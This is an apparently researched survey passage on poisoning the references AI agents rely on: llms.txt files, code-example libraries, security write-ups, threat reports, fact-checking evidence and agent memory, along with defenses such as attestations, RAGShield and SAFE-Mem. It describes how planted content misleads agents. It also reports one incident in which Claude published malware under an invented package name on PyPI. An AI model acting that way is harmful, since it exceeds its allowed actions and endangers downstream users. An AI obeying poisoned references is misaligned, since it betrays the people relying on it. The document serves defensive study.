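Bagmar and Saraf call the guardrail a feasibility demonstration. They tested it on the attacks it was designed to catch, and it doesn't cover every way of installing a Python package. They didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it and writes the documentation to evade it. They also didn't compare agents with human developers, so the study can't show that agents are worse at noticing these attacks. Its main practical result is that a fixed rule can check sources and versions on every installation, whether or not the model notices a problem. But the rule consults PyPI and OSV, and a false entry in either could change its decision.

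### Documentation written for AI agents

An llms.txt file is a website's guide for AI systems. It usually summarizes the site briefly and links to its important pages, and a software company may add installation commands. The convention dates from September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. A website plugin had produced two thirds of them, so many site owners may never have read their own file. A few files contained prompt injections.

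An attacker may not need to alter the file. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes how researchers at Pandex looked for references to packages and web domains that were missing, misspelled, moved or out of date. They found 237 in 8,565 files. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives the total as 8,265 files and reports that 120 of them (about 1.5%), each on a different site, pointed to names nobody had registered.

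Some of these names may have come from an AI model that wrote the documentation, as with react-codeshift. Others had more ordinary causes, such as a renamed product, an abandoned package or a copying error. In either case, an agent reading a genuine company page finds an instruction to install something whose name a stranger can claim.

The Pandex researchers registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when someone installed them. The first report came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar says a Fortune 500 company appeared in less than an hour and a few dozen more followed. The researchers also found that someone else had already published real malware under one name.

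The earliest report may have come from a security scanner, as with the first downloads of react-codeshift. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident in which Claude found a nonexistent package in a test document and published malware under that name on the real PyPI. One of the 15 outside systems that downloaded it was a security company's scanner. Reports from inside large companies are stronger evidence that the documentation led to real installations, but like download counts, they don't show who ran the command.

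Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 28% of the sites it studied had an llms.txt file, and that 97% of those files received no visits in May 2026. Named AI tools made about a fifth of the requests for the rest, with Claude Code the second most frequent. An attacker who picked a site at random would probably reach nobody. Agents are more likely to consult documentation for software that people use, which is also where installation commands appear.

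webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found that the format's specification has no provision for signatures, authentication or integrity checks, though as of June 2026 the article had no documented case of an attacker tampering with a file. A signature would show that the file came from the company and that nobody had altered it since, but it would not have exposed the names Pandex found, because those files came from the companies' own sites.

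A user who opens a page to check an agent's advice may see different content from what the agent received. webhosting.today describes a demonstration by the security company SPLX in which a website detected AI crawlers and served them false content that other visitors did not see. The AI systems then repeated that content as fact.

In the PromptMink campaign, which also used promotional posts, attackers gave decoy packages documentation meant to persuade models. A README of this kind can perfectly match its package's registry entry because the same attacker wrote both.

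Site owners can fix the unclaimed names more easily. They can look up every package and domain their documentation mentions, then correct or remove any they don't recognize. They also need to confirm who owns each one, since a stranger may already have registered an abandoned name.

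## What happens when security advice and evidence are falsified?

Some reference collections are meant to make AI systems safer by supplying secure code to imitate, records of past vulnerabilities, reports about hacking groups or evidence for checking public claims. Designers add these collections to correct a model's mistakes, but a false entry can make the correction wrong. Most experiments on this problem tested code generators, security agents and fact-checkers, not guardrails. The fact-checkers are the most like guardrails because they consult a collection and return a verdict.

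### Insecure examples in a code library

ImportSnare changed which package a code generator chose. An attacker can also plant security flaws in the example programs that some generators retrieve. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a library of about 12,000 repaired functions from real projects. The simulated attacker knew what users would ask for and added flawed functions that resembled each request.

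One flawed function per request raised the share of vulnerable code from 29% to 48% with Code Llama, and from 26% to 42% with GPT-4o. According to the study's abstract, a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. But Code Llama's rate was already 29% with a clean library, so the attack added 19 percentage points.

Those figures come from a search based on embeddings, where 38% of the retrieved examples were flawed. A keyword search retrieved flawed examples only 5% of the time, and the share of vulnerable code rose by 3 to 6 points. The attacker had chosen the examples with an embedding model, so keyword search might retrieve more of them if an attacker prepared for it. An attacker who couldn't predict the requests had to plant far more flawed examples. Adding flawed functions equal to a fifth of the library raised Code Llama's rate of vulnerable code to 36%.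 A language model judged which outputs were vulnerable, and manual inspection found it 77–81% accurate, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

### Good advice against bad examples

The same researchers and one new colleague then built a defense called CodeGuarder, which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Give LLMs a Security Course*. It leaves the code library alone and adds a separate collection of security knowledge, drawn from real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Each entry records what a piece of code was for, why it was vulnerable and how to fix it. CodeGuarder works in four steps:

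1. A language model splits the user's request into smaller tasks, such as allocating memory or copying text.
2. A search finds the security entries whose code did something similar to each task.
3. The software estimates each task's risk from how often language models make the mistakes in those entries, and keeps the five riskiest tasks.
4. The code generator receives the request, the usual code examples and the security entries for those tasks.

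CodeGuarder is part of the scaffold and can't block anything. It acts before the model writes the code, whereas SOSecure prompts the model to revise code it has already written. The table shows the average share of secure code across four models and four programming languages.

| Code library | Secure code without CodeGuarder | Secure code with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
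| Five flawed examples aimed at each request | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Flawed examples aimed at common tasks | 60.1% | 73.2% |

The models did better on the heavily poisoned library with CodeGuarder than on a clean library without it. The paper reports improvements of 20%, 32% and 22%. These are relative to the starting rates, and the absolute gains are 12 to 16 percentage points.

*CodePoisonRAG*, published in September 2026, gave CodeGuarder a harder test. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) altered secure functions so that each still worked but contained a flaw they had chosen, and added comments that falsely described the code as safe. They put 85 of these functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, into a library with 12,053 benign entries. The flaws belonged to ten classes of weakness, including SQL injection, where a user's input can change a database command, and buffer overflow, where input spills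 into neighboring memory.

Each poisoned function targeted one programming task, and the test requests covered exactly those tasks. An attack succeeded if the search retrieved the matching function and the model's code contained the chosen flaw.

| Code generator | Attack success without CodeGuarder | Attack success with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 34 of 85 (0.40) |
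| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (0.93) | 60 of 85 (0.71) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 51 of 85 (0.60) |

CodeGuarder's own security knowledge was clean throughout, so the last column measures how often good advice failed to outweigh a bad example when the model received both. In the Code Llama test, the search still retrieved 84 of the 85 poisoned functions with CodeGuarder running, so nearly all of the improvement came from how the model responded to them.

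The bad example may have an advantage because it is a complete program for the task, which the model can copy, while the model has to adapt advice that comes from other programs. The advice may also be irrelevant. Gadey, Tohn and colleagues (2026) note in *SEEK* that CodeGuarder searches for code with a similar function, which may have had a completely different security problem.

Some of the flaws would have appeared without the poisoning. When Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko replaced the poisoned functions with secure ones, Code Llama still produced the target flaw in 25 of 85 cases. Poisoning therefore raised the count by 54, to 79. They didn't report the same baseline with CodeGuarder running, so it is unclear how many of the 60 remaining flaws came from the poison.

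Removing the false safety comments barely weakened the attack on Code Llama, which succeeded 77 times instead of 79. The model was mainly copying the code, so a filter that looked for misleading comments would do little to stop the attack.

The exact success rates depend on the judge, which was again a language model. For Qwen's output, the success rates were 0.80 without CodeGuarder and 0.40 with it under the main judge, and 1.00 and 0.61 under a second model. CodeGuarder therefore lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points under both judges. All three code generators were small open models, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

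The poison also affected some programming tasks that the attacker had not anticipated. Of 50 such tasks, the search retrieved a poisoned function for eight, and six of the resulting programs contained the flaw under test.

None of these experiments put false entries into the security knowledge itself. SEEK, a newer system, organizes such knowledge by class of weakness to find relevant advice more reliably. Its threat model covers honest requests that lead to insecure code, but not a corrupted knowledge source, so its benchmark scores don't show what happens when the advice is wrong.

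### What security agents accept without checking

Security agents look for exploitable flaws in software, as a hired tester would, and they consult public write-ups of how other people attacked similar systems. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, June 2026) tested whether one false write-up could change what such an agent does. The false write-ups made plausible but untrue claims about how some piece of software behaves, and contained no commands to the agent.

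The agent could search 8,651 security write-ups. Its targets were 11 practice hacking challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. Park and colleagues counted a false claim as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on something that appeared only in the false write-up.

Adopting a false claim led some agents to dismiss a real vulnerability as impossible to exploit. Others pursued a weakness that didn't exist, or identified the right weakness but followed a plan that couldn't work. A company that uses such an agent to test its own systems could therefore receive a clean report and leave a serious flaw unfixed.

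Park and colleagues explain the results by the evidence available to the agent. They sort claims into three levels:

- **Code-verifiable:** the source code or settings in front of the agent can settle the question. The agents rejected these false claims once they examined the relevant evidence.
- **Knowledge-verifiable:** the files don't settle the question, but the model may know enough from training to reject the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had adopted.
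- **Runtime-dependent:** the answer depends on how outside software behaves when it runs, and neither the files nor the model's training provides it. Every model tested adopted these claims.

When the agents had no correct write-up to compare, Claude adopted the false claim in all five challenges it was given, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine they were given. But results could vary with the setup. In one challenge involving the SQLite database, the models adopted the false claim in that comparison, but an agent in a fuller test rejected it after finding code that contradicted it.

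In the tests on real vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-documented flaws, in Jenkins, Log4j and Spring, but adopted all seven runtime-dependent claims about flaws disclosed after its training data ended. The remaining flaw, in the database Redis, was also recent. An earlier model had adopted the false claim about it, but Opus 4.6 rejected the claim, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts.

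The seven-out-of-seven result is weaker support for the three levels than it seems, because Park and colleagues assigned the levels for the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the agent adopted the claim. The contrast between old and new vulnerabilities doesn't depend on those levels, and it suggests that false advice is most dangerous soon after a vulnerability becomes public, when there are few reliable accounts and defenders most need outside information.

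When Park and colleagues told the agent in the practice challenges to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't, adoption fell from 100% to roughly zero in all five challenges tested, and the agent went back to a strategy based on the source code. The instruction can't supply missing facts, so an agent with no source code or other evidence may become more cautious without getting closer to the right answer.

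### False threat reports

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how and with what tools. Security teams share it widely and increasingly use language models to process it, so a false report can waste their time on an invented threat or distract them from a real one. This concern predates today's chatbots. The review *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2024) lists a 2021 paper by Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*.

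Readers may not notice that a threat report is fake. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Huang and others which concluded that people could not distinguish generated threat reports from real ones, whatever their background. It also points out that a report of a new attack is hard to check because there may be no earlier account to compare it with.

Their system, AuthRank, therefore scores documents by their connections to other documents. A document gains credibility when later ones continue its discussion, and its author's earlier work also counts. In a small test, the team planted false answers to five questions about hacking groups, such as which country a group was linked to. The language model answered four correctly. It gave no answer to the fifth because the search had returned only false documents for AuthRank to rank.

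Five questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the groups were already well known. Wikipedia was the highest-scoring correct source for two of the questions. Jia and colleagues expect an attacker to have the best opportunity when few documents cover a topic, as would be the case for a newly discovered group. They also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the scoring.

Models make mistakes with genuine threat reports too. A report on one attack often mentions other groups that used the same methods, and *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that models confuse this background with the attack itself. A test of poisoned reports therefore needs a baseline with genuine ones.

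### Planted evidence for fact-checkers

Automated fact-checkers search a collection of evidence and decide whether it supports or refutes a claim. More advanced ones break the claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the answers. This gives them some protection, because a planted text about the whole claim may not affect the answers to the smaller questions.

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that also targets the smaller questions. The researchers ran it against two automated fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, both running on GPT-4o-mini, using real claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. They included only claims that each system had judged correctly before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim had its own evidence collection, averaging 823 web texts, so a poison rate of 1% means about eight planted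 texts. The researchers added these to the collections and published nothing online.

| Result | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed, 1% poison | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| Verdict reversed or otherwise wrong, 1% poison | 55.8% | 65.3% |
| Planted share of the evidence retrieved, 1% poison | 64.8% | 25.4% |
| Verdict reversed, 8% poison | 63.6% | 59.9% |
| Verdict reversed, 1% poison, with a filter for similar texts | 26.0% | 26.6% |
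| Verdict reversed, 1% planted commands instead of false evidence | 19.3% | 16.1% |

A verdict is reversed when the system endorses a false claim or rejects a true one. At the 1% rate, planted texts reversed slightly more of InFact's verdicts than DEFAME's, even though they made up a much smaller share of what InFact retrieved. Keeping most false evidence out of the search results is therefore not enough if the false texts that remain address the questions that decide the verdict.

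False evidence also worked much better than prompt injection. Planted commands that told the system which verdict to give reversed fewer than one verdict in five.

Fact-checkers usually publish reasons for their verdicts so that readers can judge them. The attacker used these reasons to find the parts of a claim that mattered most. When He and colleagues instead spread the planted texts evenly across the smaller questions, reversals at the 1% rate fell to 34.6% for DEFAME and 33.6% for InFact. Hiding the reasons would make the attack somewhat harder, but it would also make honest mistakes harder for the public to find.

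Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, later studied a related threat, training-data poisoning rather than corpus poisoning. They put false sentences into the evidence used to train a fact-checker, then tested it with clean evidence. Its F1 score fell by as much as 47% on a test with six possible verdicts, from an already low 0.280 to 0.148, and by at most 15% on a test with three.

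Qazi and colleagues also built a filter that detected 70–86% of the false sentences. An older filter detected only 27–38%, although its developers had reported 94% accuracy against other attacks. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) concludes that existing defenses are insufficient against manipulated evidence.

### Claims that a system can test

Even if a code example includes a claim that it is safe, a system can scan the program generated from it for known flaws, or run the program in isolation and give it hostile input. The code generators in CodePoisonRAG did neither. A harness that can run code could add such a test before accepting the program, and the test would work the same way whether a flaw came from a poisoned example or from the model's own tendencies.

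Many of the runtime-dependent claims in *Poisoned Playbooks* are also testable in principle. An agent with permission could check a write-up's claim that a built-in protection stops an attack by installing the exact version of the software in an isolated environment and testing it there. None of the agents tried this. Park and colleagues accept that some of these claims may become easier to verify as agents get better tools, so their third level partly reflects what current agents do rather than what can be verified.

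Tests are better at exposing false reassurance than false alarms. One successful attack in a test environment proves that a supposedly harmless flaw is dangerous, but a failed attack proves much less, because the tester may have used the wrong settings or missed another route. This gives an advantage to someone who plants a false warning about a harmless program, since no number of uneventful runs can fully prove a program safe. Similarly, the poisoned guardrails refused harmless requests more readily than they allowed harmful ones.

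Other claims can't be checked by running a program, such as which government supports a hacking group or whether a company asked the public for donations. A fact-checker can sometimes consult a primary record, such as the text of a law, but it then relies on that record being authentic. If the only available reports are false, as in AuthRank's unanswered question, the safest response may be to give no verdict. A question-answering system can do that with little harm, but a guardrail still has to allow the action, block it or pass it to a person. An attacker who only wants to cause delay may therefore succeed even when the guardrail correctly gives no verdict.

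## What can checking the origin of a reference prove?

When nobody can test a claim directly, a guardrail can still check who supplied it and whether anyone has altered it since. Software registries do this with hashes, signatures and attestations, and two research systems from 2026 apply similar checks to text that AI models retrieve. These checks can reveal a lot about an entry's history, but they can't prove that the entry is true or that its author meant well.

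### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a string of 256 bits, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An operator can therefore record a document's hash and recompute it later. If the two hashes match, the operator can conclude that the document has not changed.

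The match doesn't show whether the document was safe to begin with. When attackers uploaded compromised versions of LiteLLM to PyPI in March 2026, the files had valid hashes, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* points out, because each hash was computed from the malicious file.

A digital signature links a file to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer's software computes the file's hash and processes it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches the key and the file's exact content. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed the file, but anyone who steals the key can make equally valid signatures.

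An attestation is a signed statement of where something came from. For a software package, it typically gives the file's hash, the source code repository and the automated process that built the package. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* explains that the cloud service running the build supplies these facts in a signed token, so the maintainer doesn't have to vouch for them.

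| Check | What a pass proves | How a malicious file can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The content is the same as when someone recorded the hash | It was already malicious at that time |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this content | The signer is hostile, or a thief has the key |
| Build attestation | A named process in a named repository produced this file | The repository contains malicious code |

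### How PyPI and npm use attestations

Both registries base their attestations on trusted publishing, which replaces the long-lived passwords, or tokens, that maintainers used to store. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which workflow (an automated build and release script) may publish the package. At each release, the build service issues a short-lived identity token for that workflow, and the registry compares it with the maintainer's settings.

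PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes how the same kind of identity produces a signature without a permanent key:

1. The build service gives the workflow an identity token.
2. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, the certificate authority of a free signing service called Sigstore.
3. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity.
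4. The workflow signs the attestation with the private key, which it can then throw away.
5. Public logs record the certificate and the signature. PyPI counts an attestation as verified only if it includes proof of both log entries.

The logs also let a project search for signatures under its own identity that it doesn't recognize.

PyPI (2024) announced that projects publishing through GitHub's build service with the standard publishing tool would get attestations by default. npm followed in July 2025. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, the registry generates attestations automatically when a public package is published from a public repository through trusted publishing. Packages from private repositories don't get them.

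According to the documentation, npm accepts manual releases, and it accepts the older tokens unless the maintainer disallows them, although GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) stated that npm would accept releases only from the authorized workflow. A missing attestation is therefore suspicious in a project that has always published them, but means little in one that never has.

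PyPI suggests trusting the first publisher seen for a package, then investigating if a later release comes from a different publisher or has no attestation. The LiteLLM attackers bypassed the project's normal build process, so this rule would have exposed their uploads if the earlier releases had carried attestations.

Checking a reference's origin would not expose an attacker who had taken over the build process itself. In August 2026, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one npm package, all with valid provenance. Harness, a software company, found the same pattern in a worm called ChainDrop. Some of the infected packages came from the projects' own authorized workflows, so their attestations correctly described where they were built. A month later, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing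 in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

PyPI's documentation acknowledges this limit: "An attestation will tell you where a PyPI package came from". The user has to decide whether to trust that place. npm puts a green check mark on versions that have provenance, which a hurried developer could easily mistake for a safety rating. npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains that the mark leads to the source code, the build file and the public log entry. Somebody still has to read the code to judge whether it is safe.

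### The abandoned names in npm's trust check

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in the identity check behind npm's trusted publishing. npm recorded the authorized repository by its GitHub name (the owner's name plus the project's name). The check treated whoever held this name as the party the maintainer had authorized.

If a maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted a package's GitHub repository, a stranger could claim the old name and gain permission to publish the package without stealing a password. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number, and the identity tokens contained both. But npm ignored these numbers until the repository had published its first release, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). The flaw exposed only packages whose maintainers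 had set up trusted publishing but never used it from that repository.

Bloom found more than 1,500 such packages. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that they had over 10 million downloads in total and more than a million a month, an average of several hundred a month per package. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a package of their own. The hijacked release carried a valid attestation that accurately named the repository the simulated attacker controlled.

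PyPI's rule about changed publishers would have flagged that release, because the repository had never published the package before. It would also have flagged a maintainer's genuine first release through trusted publishing, so a user who saw the warning would have needed another way to tell the two apart.

GitHub already blocks the reuse of some popular names, and Bloom says it left those out of its count. Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Nobody knows whether attackers used it. On October 2, GitHub announced that trusted-publishing settings now expire unless the repository publishes successfully within 48 hours. The first release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether this also applies to settings used to publish before the change.

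In April, GitHub (2026) had already announced a fix for the same problem in the tokens that its build service uses to log in to cloud providers. The new owner of a recycled name could have used those tokens to gain access meant for the old owner. GitHub added the permanent numbers to the tokens, but npm's separate check kept relying on names for another five months.

Maintainers may also have more names to look after. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that one package can now have several authorized repositories and workflows. Maintainers no longer have to keep old tokens for special cases, but each extra setting adds another way to publish.

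AI agents could spread a hijacked release quickly. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the packages that were open to takeover, though there is no report that anyone had taken it over.

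### A slopsquatted package with a valid attestation

No flaw is needed for a malicious package to have a perfectly good attestation. Suppose a model invents a package name, and a stranger registers it and publishes malware there from a public repository, using trusted publishing as npm recommends. A week later, a coding agent proposes to install the package. The guardrail could run these checks:

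| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file match its hash? | Yes | Nobody altered it after the stranger published it |
| Is the signature valid? | Yes | The stranger's own workflow signed it |
| Did the authorized repository build it? | Yes | The stranger chose which repository to authorize |
| Is the publisher the same as for earlier releases? | Yes | The package has had only one publisher |
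| Has the package existed for at least 30 days? | No | The stranger registered the name a week ago |
| Does the operator already trust this publisher? | No | Nobody has reviewed the stranger's work |

The first four answers are correct, but none is a reason to install the package. A guardrail that checks only for a valid attestation will approve it, as will one that checks only whether the name exists. The fifth check, which Bagmar and Saraf included in their guardrail, works until the package is a month old.

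Attestations are more useful when the guardrail has an expected publisher to check them against. The stranger can't get an attestation that names Google's repository, so a check for Google's identity would catch a fake copy of a Google package. An invented package has no rightful publisher, so the guardrail has nothing to compare its attestation with.

The last check avoids this problem by allowing only publishers that the operator has already approved. It would block the stranger, but it would also block every honest developer whom nobody has reviewed. The attestation can still help reviewers, since it shows exactly which source code went into the package. After an attack, investigators can also use it to look for other packages from the same repository.

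### Signed documents in RAGShield

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies the same idea to the documents that a language model retrieves. The system is meant for government services that answer questions about taxes and benefits. A guardrail with a written policy or a library of cases could use the same kind of check, though Patil did not test the system as a guardrail.

In RAGShield, each document arrives with an attestation containing its hash, source, the time and a signature. RAGShield rejects a document if the signature is missing or invalid. It also gives each source a trust score, from 1.0 for official legal texts to 0.1 for unsigned material, and multiplies this score by the document's similarity to the question. Unsigned documents therefore rank low, much as Membrane gave unvetted entries a low weight.

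Patil's main theorem concerns attackers who can't produce a valid signature. Let p be the share of documents in the corpus that have valid attestations, and let ASR₀ be the attack success rate without any defense. With the attestation check in place, the theorem states:

ASR ≤ (1 − p) × ASR₀

If every document has an attestation, p is 1 and the attack success rate is zero. This follows from the assumptions that the software rejects every new document without a valid signature, every authorized signer is honest, and nobody changes a document after it enters.

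The bound is less reliable when some documents lack attestations. Patil reasons that the attacker can plant material only in the unattested part, and concludes that the attack's success rate shrinks in proportion to the size of that part. This requires a further assumption, that success is proportional to the share of the corpus an attacker can reach. Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, 99% of them attested, and the attack would succeed 90% of the time without a defense. The theorem caps the rate with attestations at 0.9%. But the unattested 1% is 10,000 documents, and Patil cites PoisonedRAG's finding that five planted texts among millions can succeed more than 90% of the time. If an attacker can alter five of those 10,000 documents, the real rate could be far higher than 0.9%.

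That share may be large. Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system, although the Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register. Forum threads and the README files of small projects are even less likely to be signed.

Patil tested RAGShield on 500 Wikipedia passages with 200 questions and 63 attack documents from five kinds of attacker. The figures are attack success rates.

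| Attacker | No defense | Attestation layer alone | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without an attestation | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider with a valid signing key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a validly signed document | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who knows the defense and adds false supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

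The signatures stopped only the first two attackers. The attestation layer did nothing against a hostile insider, whose documents had valid signatures. The hidden text also came with valid signatures, but RAGShield caught it because the same layer strips invisible characters and blocks documents that contain too many of them.

The full system stopped the insiders by comparing the content of new documents with material already in the corpus. When Patil switched off the attestation check, these comparisons still held all five attackers to a 0% success rate, so this experiment can't show how much signatures add. The main reason to keep signatures is that an outsider can't get around them by writing a more convincing forgery, which might evade a comparison of content.

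In a sixth attack, an insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies that each had a single number changed, for example a date from 1788 to 1789. RAGShield examined documents only when they first arrived, and 17.5% of these attacks succeeded. Rechecking the stored hashes later could have revealed the changes. Patil recommends doing this and requiring a new attestation for every edit. An insider with a signing key could still attest to the false version, but there would be a record of who signed it.

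RAGShield also relies on a clean starting corpus. When 5% of the original documents were poisoned, 5.7% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% were poisoned, 12.9% succeeded.

These results come from a small prototype that imitated real signatures with a simpler method in which the signer and the checker share one secret. The test therefore did not cover the difficult work of issuing and protecting keys for many agencies. The false alarm rate of 0% came from harmless questions about encyclopedia passages. The test did not measure how often RAGShield would block a genuine update, such as a change in a tax allowance, that contradicts older documents.

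### Authority from the channel in SAFE-Mem

Most of what an AI agent reads has no signature, but the agent's software records whether each sentence came from the user, a web page, an email or a tool. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) protects the long-term memory of AI agents by using this record to decide what each memory may influence. The paper does not test the system on guardrails.

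SAFE-Mem sorts stored claims into five kinds, according to how much they could control the agent's behavior:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description is only a record of what a source said. An attribute is a fact about a person or thing, such as where someone lives. Preferences and rules guide the agent's choices. A permission allows an action or specifies whom the agent should trust.

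Each claim c has a kind κ(c), which a language model assigns, and an authority α(c), which depends on the channel. The user's own words can establish anything up to a permission. Text from a web page or email can establish only a description. The claim's effective level is the lower of the two:

λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

For each new request, the system works out what level of claim the answer needs and withholds every memory below it. It also checks whose authority is involved, so one user's statements can't set another user's preferences.

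Li and colleagues describe a review of password managers with a hidden line claiming that the user's team has approved one of the products. The claim is worded as a permission, but it came from a web page, so SAFE-Mem treats it as a description. If the user later asks what the review said, the agent can report the claim. If the user asks which product the team should adopt, the agent can't use the claim, because that answer needs a preference and the claim counts only as a description. Signing the page with the user's name doesn't change this, because the signature is also text from the page.

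The main test used 2,999 attacks from MPBench, a collection of poisoned web pages, emails and documents. An attack succeeded if the agent later endorsed or acted on the planted memory. Recall is the share of 249 genuine requests to remember something for which the agent later gave the correct answer. The table also includes TMA-NM, an earlier defense that withholds everything derived from outside content.

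| Model | Attack success: no defense | TMA-NM | SAFE-Mem | Recall: no defense | TMA-NM | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 75.9% | 9.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 79.5% | 9.6% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 2.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 2.0% | 83.1% |

TMA-NM stopped slightly more attacks on three of the four models, but the agents forgot nearly everything users had asked them to remember. Users often make these requests while sharing a document, and TMA-NM discards the request along with the document. SAFE-Mem evaluates each sentence separately, so it can keep the user's instruction without giving the document the same authority.

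A language model scored the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 83.5% of a sample of 200. In 27 of the 33 disagreements, the model counted an attack as successful when the human did not, so the true success rates may be somewhat lower.

Attackers who knew about SAFE-Mem's design gained little against it. When Li and colleagues added a forged request to remember the planted claim, attack success rose from 10.9% to 30.9% against an unprotected Claude Haiku 5.5, but only from 1.5% to 2.1% with SAFE-Mem. Repeating a claim on several pages did not raise its authority either.

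Withholding the claims in low-authority memories prevented more attacks than labeling them. When the model instead received these memories with a marker limiting them to description, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini. A guardrail that only adds "source: public forum" to a retrieved passage and lets the model decide how to use it may therefore get only part of the protection.

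SAFE-Mem can also stop an action after the model has been misled. In a test with shared medical records and GPT-4o-mini, a hostile user planted notes that steered other users' questions toward the wrong patient. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases. SAFE-Mem blocked all of that code before it ran, because the patient's identifier came only from another user's notes. Without the check on whose authority applied, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

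The protection depends on an accurate record of the channel, which Li and colleagues assume an attacker can't forge. npm made a comparable assumption about repository names. An agent's software is better placed to identify whether a sentence came from its user, but a mistake would give outside text the user's full authority. Users can also grant that authority themselves, for instance by agreeing when an assistant suggests remembering a recommendation from a web page.

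False facts are a larger gap. If a developer asks which package to use, SAFE-Mem treats the question as one about preferences and withholds a stranger's stored recommendation. If the developer asks whether one package has replaced another, SAFE-Mem treats the question as one about the state of the world, which a description is enough to answer. A false forum post can then reach the model even though its origin is correctly recorded. Li and colleagues place such attacks outside SAFE-Mem's scope and suggest pairing it with defenses that evaluate a memory's content.

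## What does vetting the corpus catch, and what does it cost?

An entry can be false even if its origin is recorded correctly. Keeping false entries out therefore requires curation, which means using people, rules or filters to decide which entries to admit or keep based on the entries themselves. Most of the evidence on curation comes from package registries, and none of the tests below measured a guardrail.

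| Form of curation | What it stops | What gets past it | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list or private mirror | Packages that nobody has approved, including slopsquatted ones | A malicious new version, if the list approves names only | The company's own staff |
| Human review | Harm that a reviewer can recognize | Well-hidden harm, and entries that turn harmful later | Maintainers or moderators |
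| Frozen snapshot | Everything published after its date | Anything harmful already in it | Whoever chooses and renews the date |
| Waiting period | Malware that someone finds in time | Malware that stays hidden for longer | Security companies, users and registry staff |
| Registry takedown | Further downloads from that registry | Copies installed or stored elsewhere | People who report malware, and registry staff |
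| Automatic filter | Entries with known signs of poison | Poison that resembles ordinary entries | Software, and people who check what it flags |

### Lists, reviewers and snapshots

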